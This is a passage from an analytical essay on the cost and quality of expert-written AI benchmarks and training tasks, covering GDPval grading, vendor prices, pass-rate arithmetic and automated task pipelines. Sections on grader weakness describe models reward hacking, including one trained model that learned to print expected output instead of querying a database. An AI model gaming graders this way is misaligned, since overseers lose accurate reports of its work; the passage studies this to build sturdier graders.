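Each task went through at least three human reviews and an average of five, for a total of about 6,600 reviews, compared with 5,097 for SWE-bench Verified. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, someone from the occupation confirmed that a colleague could do it with the context provided, and a third reviewer worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. At first, OpenAI's researchers read every task themselves. They promoted the best writers to reviewers, and the best reviewers to lead reviewers who trained others. A startup founder told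 Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality are harder than finding experts, and OpenAI seems to have managed both with this system.

The finished set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Reviewers read each task to judge whether it was possible, as in the 2024 screening of SWE-bench. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe a second expert attempting the tasks from scratch.

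### How much work the tasks represent

Experts reported how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers corrected errors, but nobody timed the work as METR would have. The median for the full set is four hours, and a few tasks that take weeks raise the mean to 8.6. The tasks add up to about 11,400 hours of professional work, or about 9,200 using the seven-hour average in the paper's main text. Either total is around four times the 2,529 hours of METR's baselines.

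Patwardhan and colleagues use median US wages to value the average task at $391, which comes to about $520,000 for the full set. OpenAI could have paid more, since experts with 14 years' experience earn more than the median wage and the reviews were an additional expense. The bill could have been lower if the experts had already done much of the work in their jobs.

Finished work can be cheap to buy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The projects had taken them an average of 29 hours.

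OpenAI may not have done all the recruiting itself. In the paper, it thanks unnamed "vendor partners" for their help throughout the research but doesn't explain what they did. This hardly matters for replication, because a lab that can pay for both the experts and the organising can still get the tasks made.

### Grading takes more experts

A program can't easily judge a stage plot, so OpenAI gave experts from the relevant occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. A person can accept any sensible reading of a vague request, which avoids the problem in many SWE-bench tasks, where the tests rejected valid solutions.

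But it also means testing each new model takes a lot of skilled labour. For the main results, OpenAI had each model answer the 220 released tasks three times and had three people grade each answer. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average. Grading one model could therefore take about 2,000 hours, not far short of METR's total for timing people, though ranking several models' answers together would save some of that time. At about $47 an hour, the rate implied by the paper's estimate of review costs, 2,000 hours would cost $94,000.

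The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a comparison as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 71%, but two graders who ignored the work and randomly picked the human 50% of the time, the model 40% and a tie 10% would still agree 51% of the time by this measure.

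An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In the same illustration, that is 15 points better than chance, compared with 20 for a second expert. The grader was less reliable when judging the stronger OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper option but not as a full substitute for experts.

Training would need far more grading than this. Eight attempts at each of the 1,320 tasks would take experts over 10,000 hours to grade, and a training run may need many such rounds. One way to avoid this expert grading is to use a rubric, which splits the judgement into yes-or-no criteria that a model can check. GDPval now has official rubrics, and *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) uses them instead of expert comparisons to score models on 201 of the released tasks.

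### Documents, not workplaces

In most GDPval tasks, a model produces documents, spreadsheets or presentations from supplied files or web research. The model gets one request and returns one set of files. OpenAI left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people.

GDPval's requests supply details such as where to find the data, and working these out is a large part of many jobs. When OpenAI left out such details, cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham also consider GDPval's realism limited because the tasks are self-contained and there is no messy environment to search. They found that about 5% of tasks assume a date that has passed. For example, a request to forecast the energy market for early 2025 is easier once the events are on the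 web.

Later benchmarks try to add the messiness that GDPval lacks. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. The best model completed 12% of the tasks. Snorkel AI, a data vendor, advertises a "GDPval+" dataset as harder and more interactive than the original.

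GDPval is good evidence that a lab can get professionals to write requests and reference answers in bulk. It is weaker evidence about long interactive environments, where someone must also build a simulated office and keep its contents consistent.

### Why OpenAI asked others to help

In February 2026, after its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called GDPval's approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary" and asked industry and academia to invest in privately written benchmarks too. In July, it also asked the wider evaluation community for benchmarks written by experienced developers.

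These requests could mean that even OpenAI finds the labour hard to supply, though it has kept making such tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that about 100 ChatGPT users wrote tasks and rubrics for LifeVal, a test of everyday errands. The users had to show that they understood what a right answer looked like. OpenAI said it had used LifeVal for a year to "measure and improve" its models, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026).

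OpenAI more likely made the requests because it wanted benchmarks the whole industry would use. Other labs have little reason to report scores on a test that a competitor wrote, holds and grades.

### What an outside evaluator adds

If OpenAI can hire the professionals, organise the reviews and pay for the grading, an outside evaluator's advantage may be its independence, because an evaluator with no model to sell has less to gain from a high score.

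OpenAI has a lot to gain from high GDPval scores. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, amid worries that it was falling behind Google and Anthropic, it reported that the model matched or beat experts on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, according to Fortune (2025). Brand and Burnham split this into 50% wins and 21% ties. They think the combined figure is more informative because some tasks leave little room to improve on the expert's work, but OpenAI was still choosing the headline number for its own product.

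A lab that runs its own benchmark also decides how to test its competitors' models. Brand and Burnham point out that the scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. For GDPval, OpenAI gave its own models web search and a code interpreter and ran Claude through Anthropic's web app, but gave no details of how it ran Gemini or Grok. Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable to match what users of the web apps get, though they think other setups might have produced higher scores.

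OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents GDPval as a way to communicate progress on how AI can help people, but a company deciding whether to hand work over to a model may care more about its worst answers. The win rate counts a dangerous answer the same as a usable one that is slightly worse than the expert's. OpenAI therefore asked other experts to rate a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to a human. According to the paper's appendix, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

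However, OpenAI's conduct with GDPval gives some reason to trust the company. The original paper ranked a competitor's model first: Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the experts on 47.6% of tasks. It also disclosed that the automated grader was less reliable on OpenAI's stronger models, and that experts might recognise unlabelled models by their style or, in Grok's case, because it sometimes referred to itself by name. A lab concerned only with its image would have left this out. This candour gives more reason to trust OpenAI's researchers than its product launches, where the commercial pressure is greater.

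### Independence also needs expert labour

Artificial Analysis provides a partly independent check without writing any tasks, by running models on the 220 that OpenAI released. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham noted that its version put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2, which suggested that Opus might beat the highest official score, 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro. By November, no OpenAI model was among the top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, though OpenAI's newest models may not have been tested yet.

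But this version uses AI judges to compare the answers, which creates other problems. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, objected to the AI judges and the unclear human baseline. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version used three AI judges and put human experts at about 1,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The current leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1,866 points. If experts were still at 1,000, it would beat them in more than 99% of comparisons. The scale is now anchored to a model, so the human level may have moved. AI judges could also favor the way models write, and checking for this would require human graders.

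Their cost may be one reason that independent organisations still rely on OpenAI's results. Epoch AI takes its GDPval scores from the official leaderboard.

Any lab could also have trained on the released tasks since September 2025, which is another weakness. An evaluator that wants results people can trust needs tasks the labs haven't seen, and experts have to write them. Artificial Analysis has built its own private test of office work. SemiAnalysis got its GDPx tasks from 14 outside partners, which Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes as startups that sell training data to AI companies. A lab that buys from one of them might end up training on tasks very similar to those in the test.

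So an evaluator needs skilled task design as well as independence, and it usually has much less money than the labs it tests. Independence matters to customers, regulators and others who have to decide whether to believe a score. It has little value for training, where a lab needs an accurate grader but doesn't need to convince anyone else. For training tasks, a lab can go directly to the companies that supplied SemiAnalysis.

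## The tasks that labs buy for training

Vendors rarely publish what they charge AI labs, so the best evidence on prices comes from the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026. Several said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. One founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare. Especially complex software engineering tasks can reach that price.

The environment often costs extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A lab can use such a copy for hundreds of tasks and reuse it for later models. Spreading the $300,000 over 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Setting up a repository for a single coding task costs relatively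 little.

In a talk for Sequoia Capital in mid-2026, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 and mentioned $2,000 as a price for legal tasks. The two ranges don't show whether prices had risen, because they come from different people and probably cover different kinds of work.

Buyers pay much more to keep a task to themselves. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and ChinaTalk gave a similar figure in November 2026. Once a vendor has made a task, selling another copy costs almost nothing, so a vendor who could sell it to four or five labs would want about that multiple to sell it to only one. The premium therefore probably reflects the value of secrecy more than any extra work. A non-exclusive price can also be lower than the cost of the labour behind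 the task, because several buyers share that cost.

### How much expert time the price covers

In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, and the company then decides what margin to add.

Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At $150 an hour, two-thirds of $2,000 pays for about nine hours of an expert's time, and two-thirds of $200 for less than one. METR spent roughly 30 hours per task on timing alone.

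Some of Mercor's tasks would take a person up to a month, Foody said. At $150 an hour, 160 hours of work would cost $24,000, more than twice his top price. Unless Mercor sells these tasks to several customers, it probably can't afford to have a second expert complete them.

### How much the labs spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Other estimates are lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025, and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if it grew fivefold from $90 million, it would reach only $450 million. The estimate covers only vendors of coding and computer-use environments, so it may miss some spending. But Wing has little reason to understate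 the market's size, since it has invested in one such vendor, according to Dina (2026), *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

*The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, relays reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also gives a price of over $1 million per environment, far above any price quoted to Barber and Denain.

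At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, but much of the money would go to environments. If a lab bought 1,000 product replicas at $300,000 each, the remaining $700 million would buy 350,000 tasks. If it also paid 4.5 times as much for exclusive rights to every task, it could afford about 78,000. That is still more than 300 times the size of METR's suite, although the typical purchased task probably gets much less checking than one of METR's.

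A billion dollars is also small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $1 billion annual budget for environments would equal about 5% of those nine months of spending, though some of that compute serves customers rather than training.

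There are no good industry-wide statistics. *Feeding the machine* quotes rough estimates from investors and insiders that labs spent over $10 billion on expert data in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the revenues of the best-known vendors. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and Surge's at close to $1 billion a year, and Mercor took in less than $614 million in 2025. The $10 billion estimate could still be right if it includes smaller vendors and what labs pay their own experts.

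Mercor's accounts are the clearest evidence of growth. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. In July, Foody said annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*). By November, he had claimed a network of more than five million experts and announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

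Foody told Sequoia's audience that certain frontier labs "might buy 50,000 tasks a month" from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such lab would pay $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all customers in the first half of the year. Even at the $2 billion annual rate, or $167 million a month, Mercor could have had only one customer paying that much. Perhaps the tasks cost much less than $2,000, or perhaps Foody was describing an order he hoped to get.

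His claim of 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter is easier to believe. If 60% of the half-year's revenue came in that quarter and two-thirds of it went to contractors, they averaged about $98 an hour, which is plausible for a mix of professions.

### Why a task must be neither too hard nor too easy

As the login example showed, a group of attempts teaches a model nothing if they all get the same score. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all succeed is pⁿ, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is therefore

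1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The chance that all eight succeed is negligible, so the group is useful only about 15% of the time. With 64 attempts, that rises to about 73%.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
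| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody's rule of thumb is that a model learns well from a task it solves once or twice in 16 attempts, a pass rate of roughly 6 to 12%.

One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The model has less left to learn from such a task, and the lab could use the compute for a harder one. The formula alone doesn't explain the cutoff, since even eight attempts would nearly always include both passes and failures.

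The right difficulty therefore depends on the model and changes during training. An interviewee described mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable after a few training steps. Vendors have to keep adjusting the difficulty of their tasks, and a task that suits one model may be useless for its successor.

Labs don't need to measure how long a training task takes a person, because the training algorithm uses only the scores.

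### Rare successes make a weak grader more dangerous

Labs most want tasks that their models seldom solve, and these tasks need especially good graders. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and tricks the grader in another 1%. Then a third of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training makes the trick more likely. If the model solved the task honestly half the time, the same trick would account for only about 2% of the rewarded attempts.

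Mercor checks its graders by running about ten attempts with the model that the customer wants to improve. AI systems and human reviewers then look at whether the scores match the quality of the work. Auriel W said vendors neglect this kind of checking. Ten attempts may not be enough. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time, and reviewers could then find the weakness only by reading the grader. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

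A pass rate of zero is ambiguous in training too. One founder's solution was a blind solve, in which a second expert tries the task without having seen the answer. If the expert succeeds, the task is solvable. Scale AI's engineers made the same kind of fresh attempt when they repaired SWE-bench Pro.

If the second expert fails, the task may still be sound, because people also fail hard tasks. A blind solve can also double the labour in a task, adding another $1,500 if the second expert also needs ten hours. A lab can save money by using blind solves only for tasks that its model never passes. If a lab has a weaker model, a stronger one that passes without cheating would also show that the task can be solved, at much lower cost. The leading labs have no stronger model to use for tasks at the limit of what models can do, so they need people more.

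### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

In August 2025, Mechanize, which stood to gain as a seller, predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task to avoid wasting training compute.

It expected the length of an attempt to grow from about 100,000 tokens to 500,000 within a year. Its estimate assumed 64 attempts at each task and a price of $15 per million tokens, which is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. One training run would then cost 500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000, or $480 per task. If a lab used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400.

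Mechanize argued that compute and good tasks are worth little without each other, so labs should increase spending on each task in proportion to the compute used to train on it. By this reasoning, a lab that spends $2,400 training on a poor task it bought for $100 should have spent more on the task.

The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Labs produce tokens for less than customers pay for them. If a lab's cost is a third of the price and the average attempt stays at 100,000 tokens, the total falls from $2,400 to $160.

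Foody said in his talk that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an openly available model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or about $280 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. A frontier lab would spend more on training and might reuse the tasks, but for smaller companies the tasks may well cost more than the compute.

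A lab can also drop a bad task before spending the full $2,400 on it. By Mechanize's figures, eight trial attempts cost $60, and the lab could drop any task on which all eight fail. It would lose 85% of the sound tasks that its model solves 2% of the time, but only 6% of those that it solves 30% of the time. With 64 attempts, it would lose 27% of the harder group, but the screening would cost $480 per task. Cheap tasks are therefore less wasteful when they are moderately difficult. This screening doesn't catch tasks with exploitable graders, because an attempt that cheats the grader counts as a pass.

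Mechanize's prediction was partly right. The $2,000 that Foody quoted for legal tasks a year later is close to "a few thousand dollars", but most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were lower. Mechanize also expected labs to move from large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time specialists who spend months on their tasks. Mercor's growth suggests that labs still buy a great deal from contractors, though Mercor's experts are not low-paid.

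A good task may be worth far more to a lab than it costs to make. But if a program could generate equally good tasks for almost nothing, the price of compute would give labs no reason to pay more for them.

### Managing the experts

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't hard to find and that the number one bottleneck is maintaining quality at scale. Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard limited the company's revenue. Vendors sell quality control, so they have reason to emphasise how hard it is. But a researcher at a "neolab" (a newer, smaller AI developer) agreed, saying it was hard to find people who could oversee the work, motivate contractors and make sure they weren't just handing in a language model's answers.

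Vendors still seem able to expand. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. A month later, a Scale AI manager quoted in Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Mercor doubled its revenue in four months, with no clear sign that prices had jumped. If expert labour were strictly unobtainable, we would expect higher prices and much slower growth.

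Any large lab could afford 5,000 legal tasks, which would cost $10 million at Foody's price. This suggests that hand-labeling thousands more tasks for each domain is feasible, although *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* claims that nobody can do it.

Growth in revenue is some evidence that the tasks are good, though not proof. Unlike the buyer of a benchmark, a lab can train on a sample of the tasks and see whether its model improves, so labs would have little reason to keep increasing their orders if most of the tasks were useless. But ChinaTalk warns that labs can waste time and money on poor environments, and that some Chinese labs reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those work.

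Mercor also manages a lot of work with few permanent employees. Its 2.5 million hours in a quarter equal about 4,800 full-time jobs, or 12 for each of its roughly 400 staff. Experienced contractors presumably supervise others, as they did for GDPval, and software does some of the checking. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, but he doesn't say how much of that goes to quality control.

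### Labs that do the work themselves

A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. Doing so lets labs avoid the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret, and they already have the experts for tasks in AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to manage human data, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it launched. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in 2025 that all the big labs were building environments themselves but also looking to vendors because the work was so complex, according to Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies*.

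Foody argues that vendors have economies of scale that labs would struggle to match. Another founder described the vendors' advantage as "they have the guys". A vendor with a large network can staff a project faster than a lab can hire. This makes vendors convenient, but labs also have their own teams, which suggests that they could manage without vendors.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors, partly so that competition will lower prices. That strategy would make little sense if only one or two of those vendors could do the work.

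The Chinese labs described in *The data industry is still immature* had a worse experience with vendors. They found the quality relatively poor, and their researchers spent a lot of time making environments by hand. Chinese labs evidently still buy data, since ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell them roughly half a billion dollars' worth. A shortage of good tasks may be easiest to miss when researchers fill the gap themselves, because their time never appears as a price.

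One neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that the best task makers are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". This is the most direct support in the interviews for the view that evaluators have a special skill, but it is one person's opinion. Another interviewee thought a very heavy user of a coding agent might be better than an AI researcher at finding what models can't yet do.

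Labs can also buy training tasks from benchmark makers or hire the people who write the tasks. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers ready-made training tasks under names such as "Terminal Bench" and "Tau 3". Scale says it keeps these tasks separate from its test sets but makes them to the same standards as its public benchmarks. The audits of SWE-bench Pro may lead some buyers to doubt those standards.

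## Training tasks made by automatic pipelines

A lab that finds vendors slow or expensive can generate its training tasks with software instead. For coding, SWE-bench's method of turning merged pull requests into graded tasks works for training as well as benchmarks.

### Training sets in the SWE-bench format

SWE-Gym, the collection that Oliva and colleagues struggled to label by hand, uses this format to train coding agents. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) cites it as evidence that tasks with a working environment and an automatic grader measurably improve agents.

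SWE-smith followed in 2025. According to *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), it plants bugs in code from GitHub and runs tests to filter the results. The original code can then serve as the reference solution and the tests that the bug breaks can serve as the grader, so SWE-smith doesn't need a suitable pull request. SWE-bench's filter rejected most pull requests, whereas a program can plant many bugs in one well-tested repository.

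Planted bugs also avoid the fault in the SWE-bench task pylint-4551, where the tests import a function that the issue never names. A planted bug damages code that already worked, so an agent can usually find every name the tests use somewhere in the repository. But no user has reported the bug, so the builders must produce a description, which can be vague or give away the answer. Repairing damaged code is also a narrower job than adding a feature.

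### What the builders took from public benchmarks

Training on a benchmark's own test tasks would make its scores unreliable. Papers on recent training sets describe steps to avoid this, though the sets do borrow other things from benchmarks.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) took its list of websites and screenshots from Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, and used a coding agent to build a working copy of each site. It excluded sites that appear in the test sets, but still relied on the varied and realistic range of websites that other people had chosen. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made tasks from 112 databases in the training portions of three public benchmarks, plus 398 tables from similar sources. Li and colleagues identified the simulated services used by each of the 104 tasks in Claw-Eval, had a model write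 new tasks for those services, and adopted Claw-Eval's scoring formula.

Labs can also use a benchmark to decide what to train. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on a target benchmark and has another model compare the successful and failed attempts to find skills the first model lacks. It keeps only skills that were missing in at least 10% of the failed attempts, and much more often in failures than in successes. For each of these skills, a generator builds an environment that trains only that skill, with the benchmark's own tools and output format. For a customer service benchmark, one environment has the model pick out a particular flight from a large database.

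A lab may need only a few hundred benchmark tasks to work out which thousands of training tasks to generate, which weakens the argument that a benchmark is too small to help with training. Using a benchmark this way also makes the resulting scores harder to interpret, because they are a fair test of general ability only if the tasks used for the final scores differ from those used to diagnose the model.

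### From a sentence to a graded task for eight cents

ClawEnvKit, a system by Li and colleagues, makes tasks for assistants such as OpenClaw, which use tools to handle email, calendars and files. A user types a request like "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty", and language models create the tasks.

One model splits the request into the actions the agent must take, the objects involved and the limits it must stay within. Another writes the instruction, chooses the tools, fills the simulated services with data and sets the scoring rules. If the task needs a service that doesn't exist yet, the model writes and tests a simulated one, then prompts the user to confirm it.

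The system then checks each task for missing fields and contradictions, such as a safety rule that forbids an action the scoring requires. It also confirms that everything in the request appears in the task and that the scoring covers it. Finally, it uses a single language model call to check whether the task is possible, which should catch an instruction such as fetching tomorrow's emails. If a task fails any check, the system tries again up to three times before giving up on it.

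When an agent attempts the task, the simulated services log every call, so the agent gets no credit for claiming to have sent an email it didn't send. Any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, 80% of the score depends on completing the task and 20% on recovering from errors that the system deliberately introduces.

Li and colleagues let a language model decide up to 55% of the completion score, a cap meant to ensure that most of every score comes from fixed rules. The cap achieves this for the total score, because completion counts for 80% of the total and the model therefore decides at most 44% of it. But every system they tested got full marks for recovering from errors, so that part of the score doesn't distinguish between agents. In the completion score, which measures whether an agent did the job, more than half can still depend on the model's grading.

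ClawEnvKit produced 1,040 tasks in 18 hours for $80, or about eight cents each. Li and colleagues call this 13,800 times cheaper than human work. That implies a human-made task costs about $1,060, or $530 an hour if each takes the two hours they assume. At $150 an hour, ClawEnvKit would be about 3,900 times cheaper.

The checks are much weaker than the human reviews in earlier cases. A ClawEnvKit task consists of an instruction, tools and scoring rules, with no reference solution to run. Until an agent passes the task, the only evidence that it is solvable is one model's answer. Li and colleagues report that generated tasks scored slightly higher than Claw-Eval's human-written ones for clarity and coherence. A language model gave the coherence scores, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't see inside Claw-Eval's graders, which put the human-written tasks at a disadvantage.

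The agents' results are a reason to doubt the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.7% on completion, and GPT-5-nano, a budget model, scored 48.9%. A sound and difficult benchmark should separate those two models. Li and colleagues conclude from such middling scores that the benchmark still challenges frontier models, but faulty tasks or noisy graders would also hold both models near 50%. The simple program that ran the models may partly explain the results, since better programs raised another model's overall score by up to 16 points.

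Li and colleagues suggest using ClawEnvKit for training but report no training experiment.

### Solving the task before writing it

Other pipelines first create a solution and then build the task from it, so a solution is known to exist. This is often called solvability by construction. MirrorCode gets a similar guarantee from an existing program.

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) begins with written descriptions of a set of tools. A model designs a database and writes code for the tools, then marks which tools produce output that another can use. A program follows these links at random to get sequences of tool calls. The model then combines the sequences and makes them harder by adding steps such as totalling a list of prices.

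Suppose one sequence finds a customer by email, looks up their orders, compares the prices and cancels the most expensive order. The pipeline drafts a matching request, runs the sequence on the database and saves the resulting state. A model then rewrites the request so that it contains only what an agent needs. An agent passes if it leaves the database in exactly the saved state, whatever steps it took.

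Running the sequence proves that the tools can produce the saved state, but not that an agent following the request would reach it. If the rewritten request is "cancel my big order" and the customer has two large orders, a careful agent may cancel the wrong one. The audits of SWE-bench found the same fault in tasks whose reference solutions worked. Requiring an exact match with the saved state can also fail an agent for a harmless extra change, such as a note on the customer's account.

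The system from Noronha and colleagues at Amazon first writes a blueprint that sets out the facts an agent must find, how to combine them and what counts as a correct answer. It then builds the data around the blueprint, adds misleading records and works out the answer from the finished data.

In Noronha and colleagues' main example, a purchasing manager doubts last week's report on his Asia-Pacific vendors and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The expected answer is that 78 of 96 metals deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time, which is below the 90% target. But the question doesn't mention metals or on-time delivery. The data also contain an 85% target for a different measure, and the grader marks an agent down for using it. A colleague who knew that the manager buys metals might guess what he meant, but the tested agents got only the question and the data. Unless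 an agent could tell from the data who was asking, it could reasonably check every Asia-Pacific vendor and fail.

Liu and colleagues avoid unclear instructions by not writing any for individual tasks. Their program strings together random but valid database operations, runs them and shows the agent only the final output. The agent has to find a query that produces the same output. In one task, a matching query pairs baseball players' batting and fielding records and counts the pairs by number of fielding errors. These counts have no obvious use, but the agent must explore the database to find the query.

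An agent could cheat by printing the output without querying the database. To prevent this, the grader runs the agent's query and the hidden one on copies of the database with 30% of the rows missing from the larger tables, and compares the results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model without these copies, it learned to cheat this way, and its accuracy on separate tasks of this kind fell to 16.8%, from 28.1% before training. Training with the copies raised it to 46.1%.

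Testing on the copies can also fail a fair answer. An output of 12 could be the number of orders in March or the number of customers in Leeds. Either query returns the 12 the agent saw, but only one will also match the hidden query on the copies. A solution always exists, but the agent may have no way to tell which query the grader will accept.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock a shop should order when storage is limited. Ordinary software finds the best possible result, and a language model then turns the problem into a simulated business whose customer demand the agent can't see directly. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a simple default strategy, and 1 means it matched the best possible result. An agent without the hidden information may be unable to reach 1, but partial credit makes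 this matter less. The 3,300 environments cost a few cents each.

### What training on generated tasks achieved

Five of these projects trained models and tested them on outside benchmarks.

| Work | Model | Generated training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-Thinking-30B | 1,078 tasks | τ²-Bench, retail | 58.8% to 74.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,600 tasks | Six data-analysis benchmarks | 9.3 points higher on average |
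| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Tasks on 97 copied websites | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% to 13.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Drills for a few missing skills | SWE-bench Verified | 26% to 41% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Three families of problems | Ten parts of a tool-use benchmark | 2.8 points higher |

The tasks may not account for all of the gains. Cai and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and let the model keep its earlier reasoning during a conversation. Their model's score on the telecom part of τ²-Bench rose from 26.3% to 76.3%, but that score also depends heavily on which model plays the customer. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in that role raised the score to 90.4% with no further training.

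The most important comparison would be to train the same model on equal numbers of generated and expert-written tasks. None of these experiments did this, though three come fairly close.

Liu and colleagues used their random tasks as a warm-up before ordinary training on human-labelled examples. On five of the six benchmarks, a warmed-up model trained on 16 labelled examples did as well as a model trained on 128 to 512 without the warm-up, so 1,600 random tasks replaced roughly 110 to 500 labelled examples. The labelled examples were mostly questions about tables, which take much less expertise than one of METR's tasks.

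Chae and colleagues compared training on their copied websites with training on a collection that merges existing web-agent datasets. A small Llama model scored about the same on live websites with either one (24.6% and 24.1%, respectively), although the merged collection overlaps with that test. On WebArena-Lite, it scored 12.7% with the copied websites and 9.1% with the merged collection. The merged collection made the Qwen model worse on both tests, apparently because the data mixes formats, so the comparison is weak evidence about human-made tasks in general.

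Kang and colleagues' result may be the strongest evidence against the idea that labs need expert-written training tasks. On τ²-Bench, training on their targeted synthetic tasks beat GRPO by 10.4 points with less than a quarter as many attempts. If the GRPO model trained directly in the benchmark's environment, as their introduction suggests, the synthetic tasks were better training material than tasks in the style of the test.

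### Human work as the yardstick

Most of these tests depend on human labour. People wrote the tasks in τ-bench and WebArena, and 93 developers screened SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI. People also labelled the answers in the data-analysis benchmarks.

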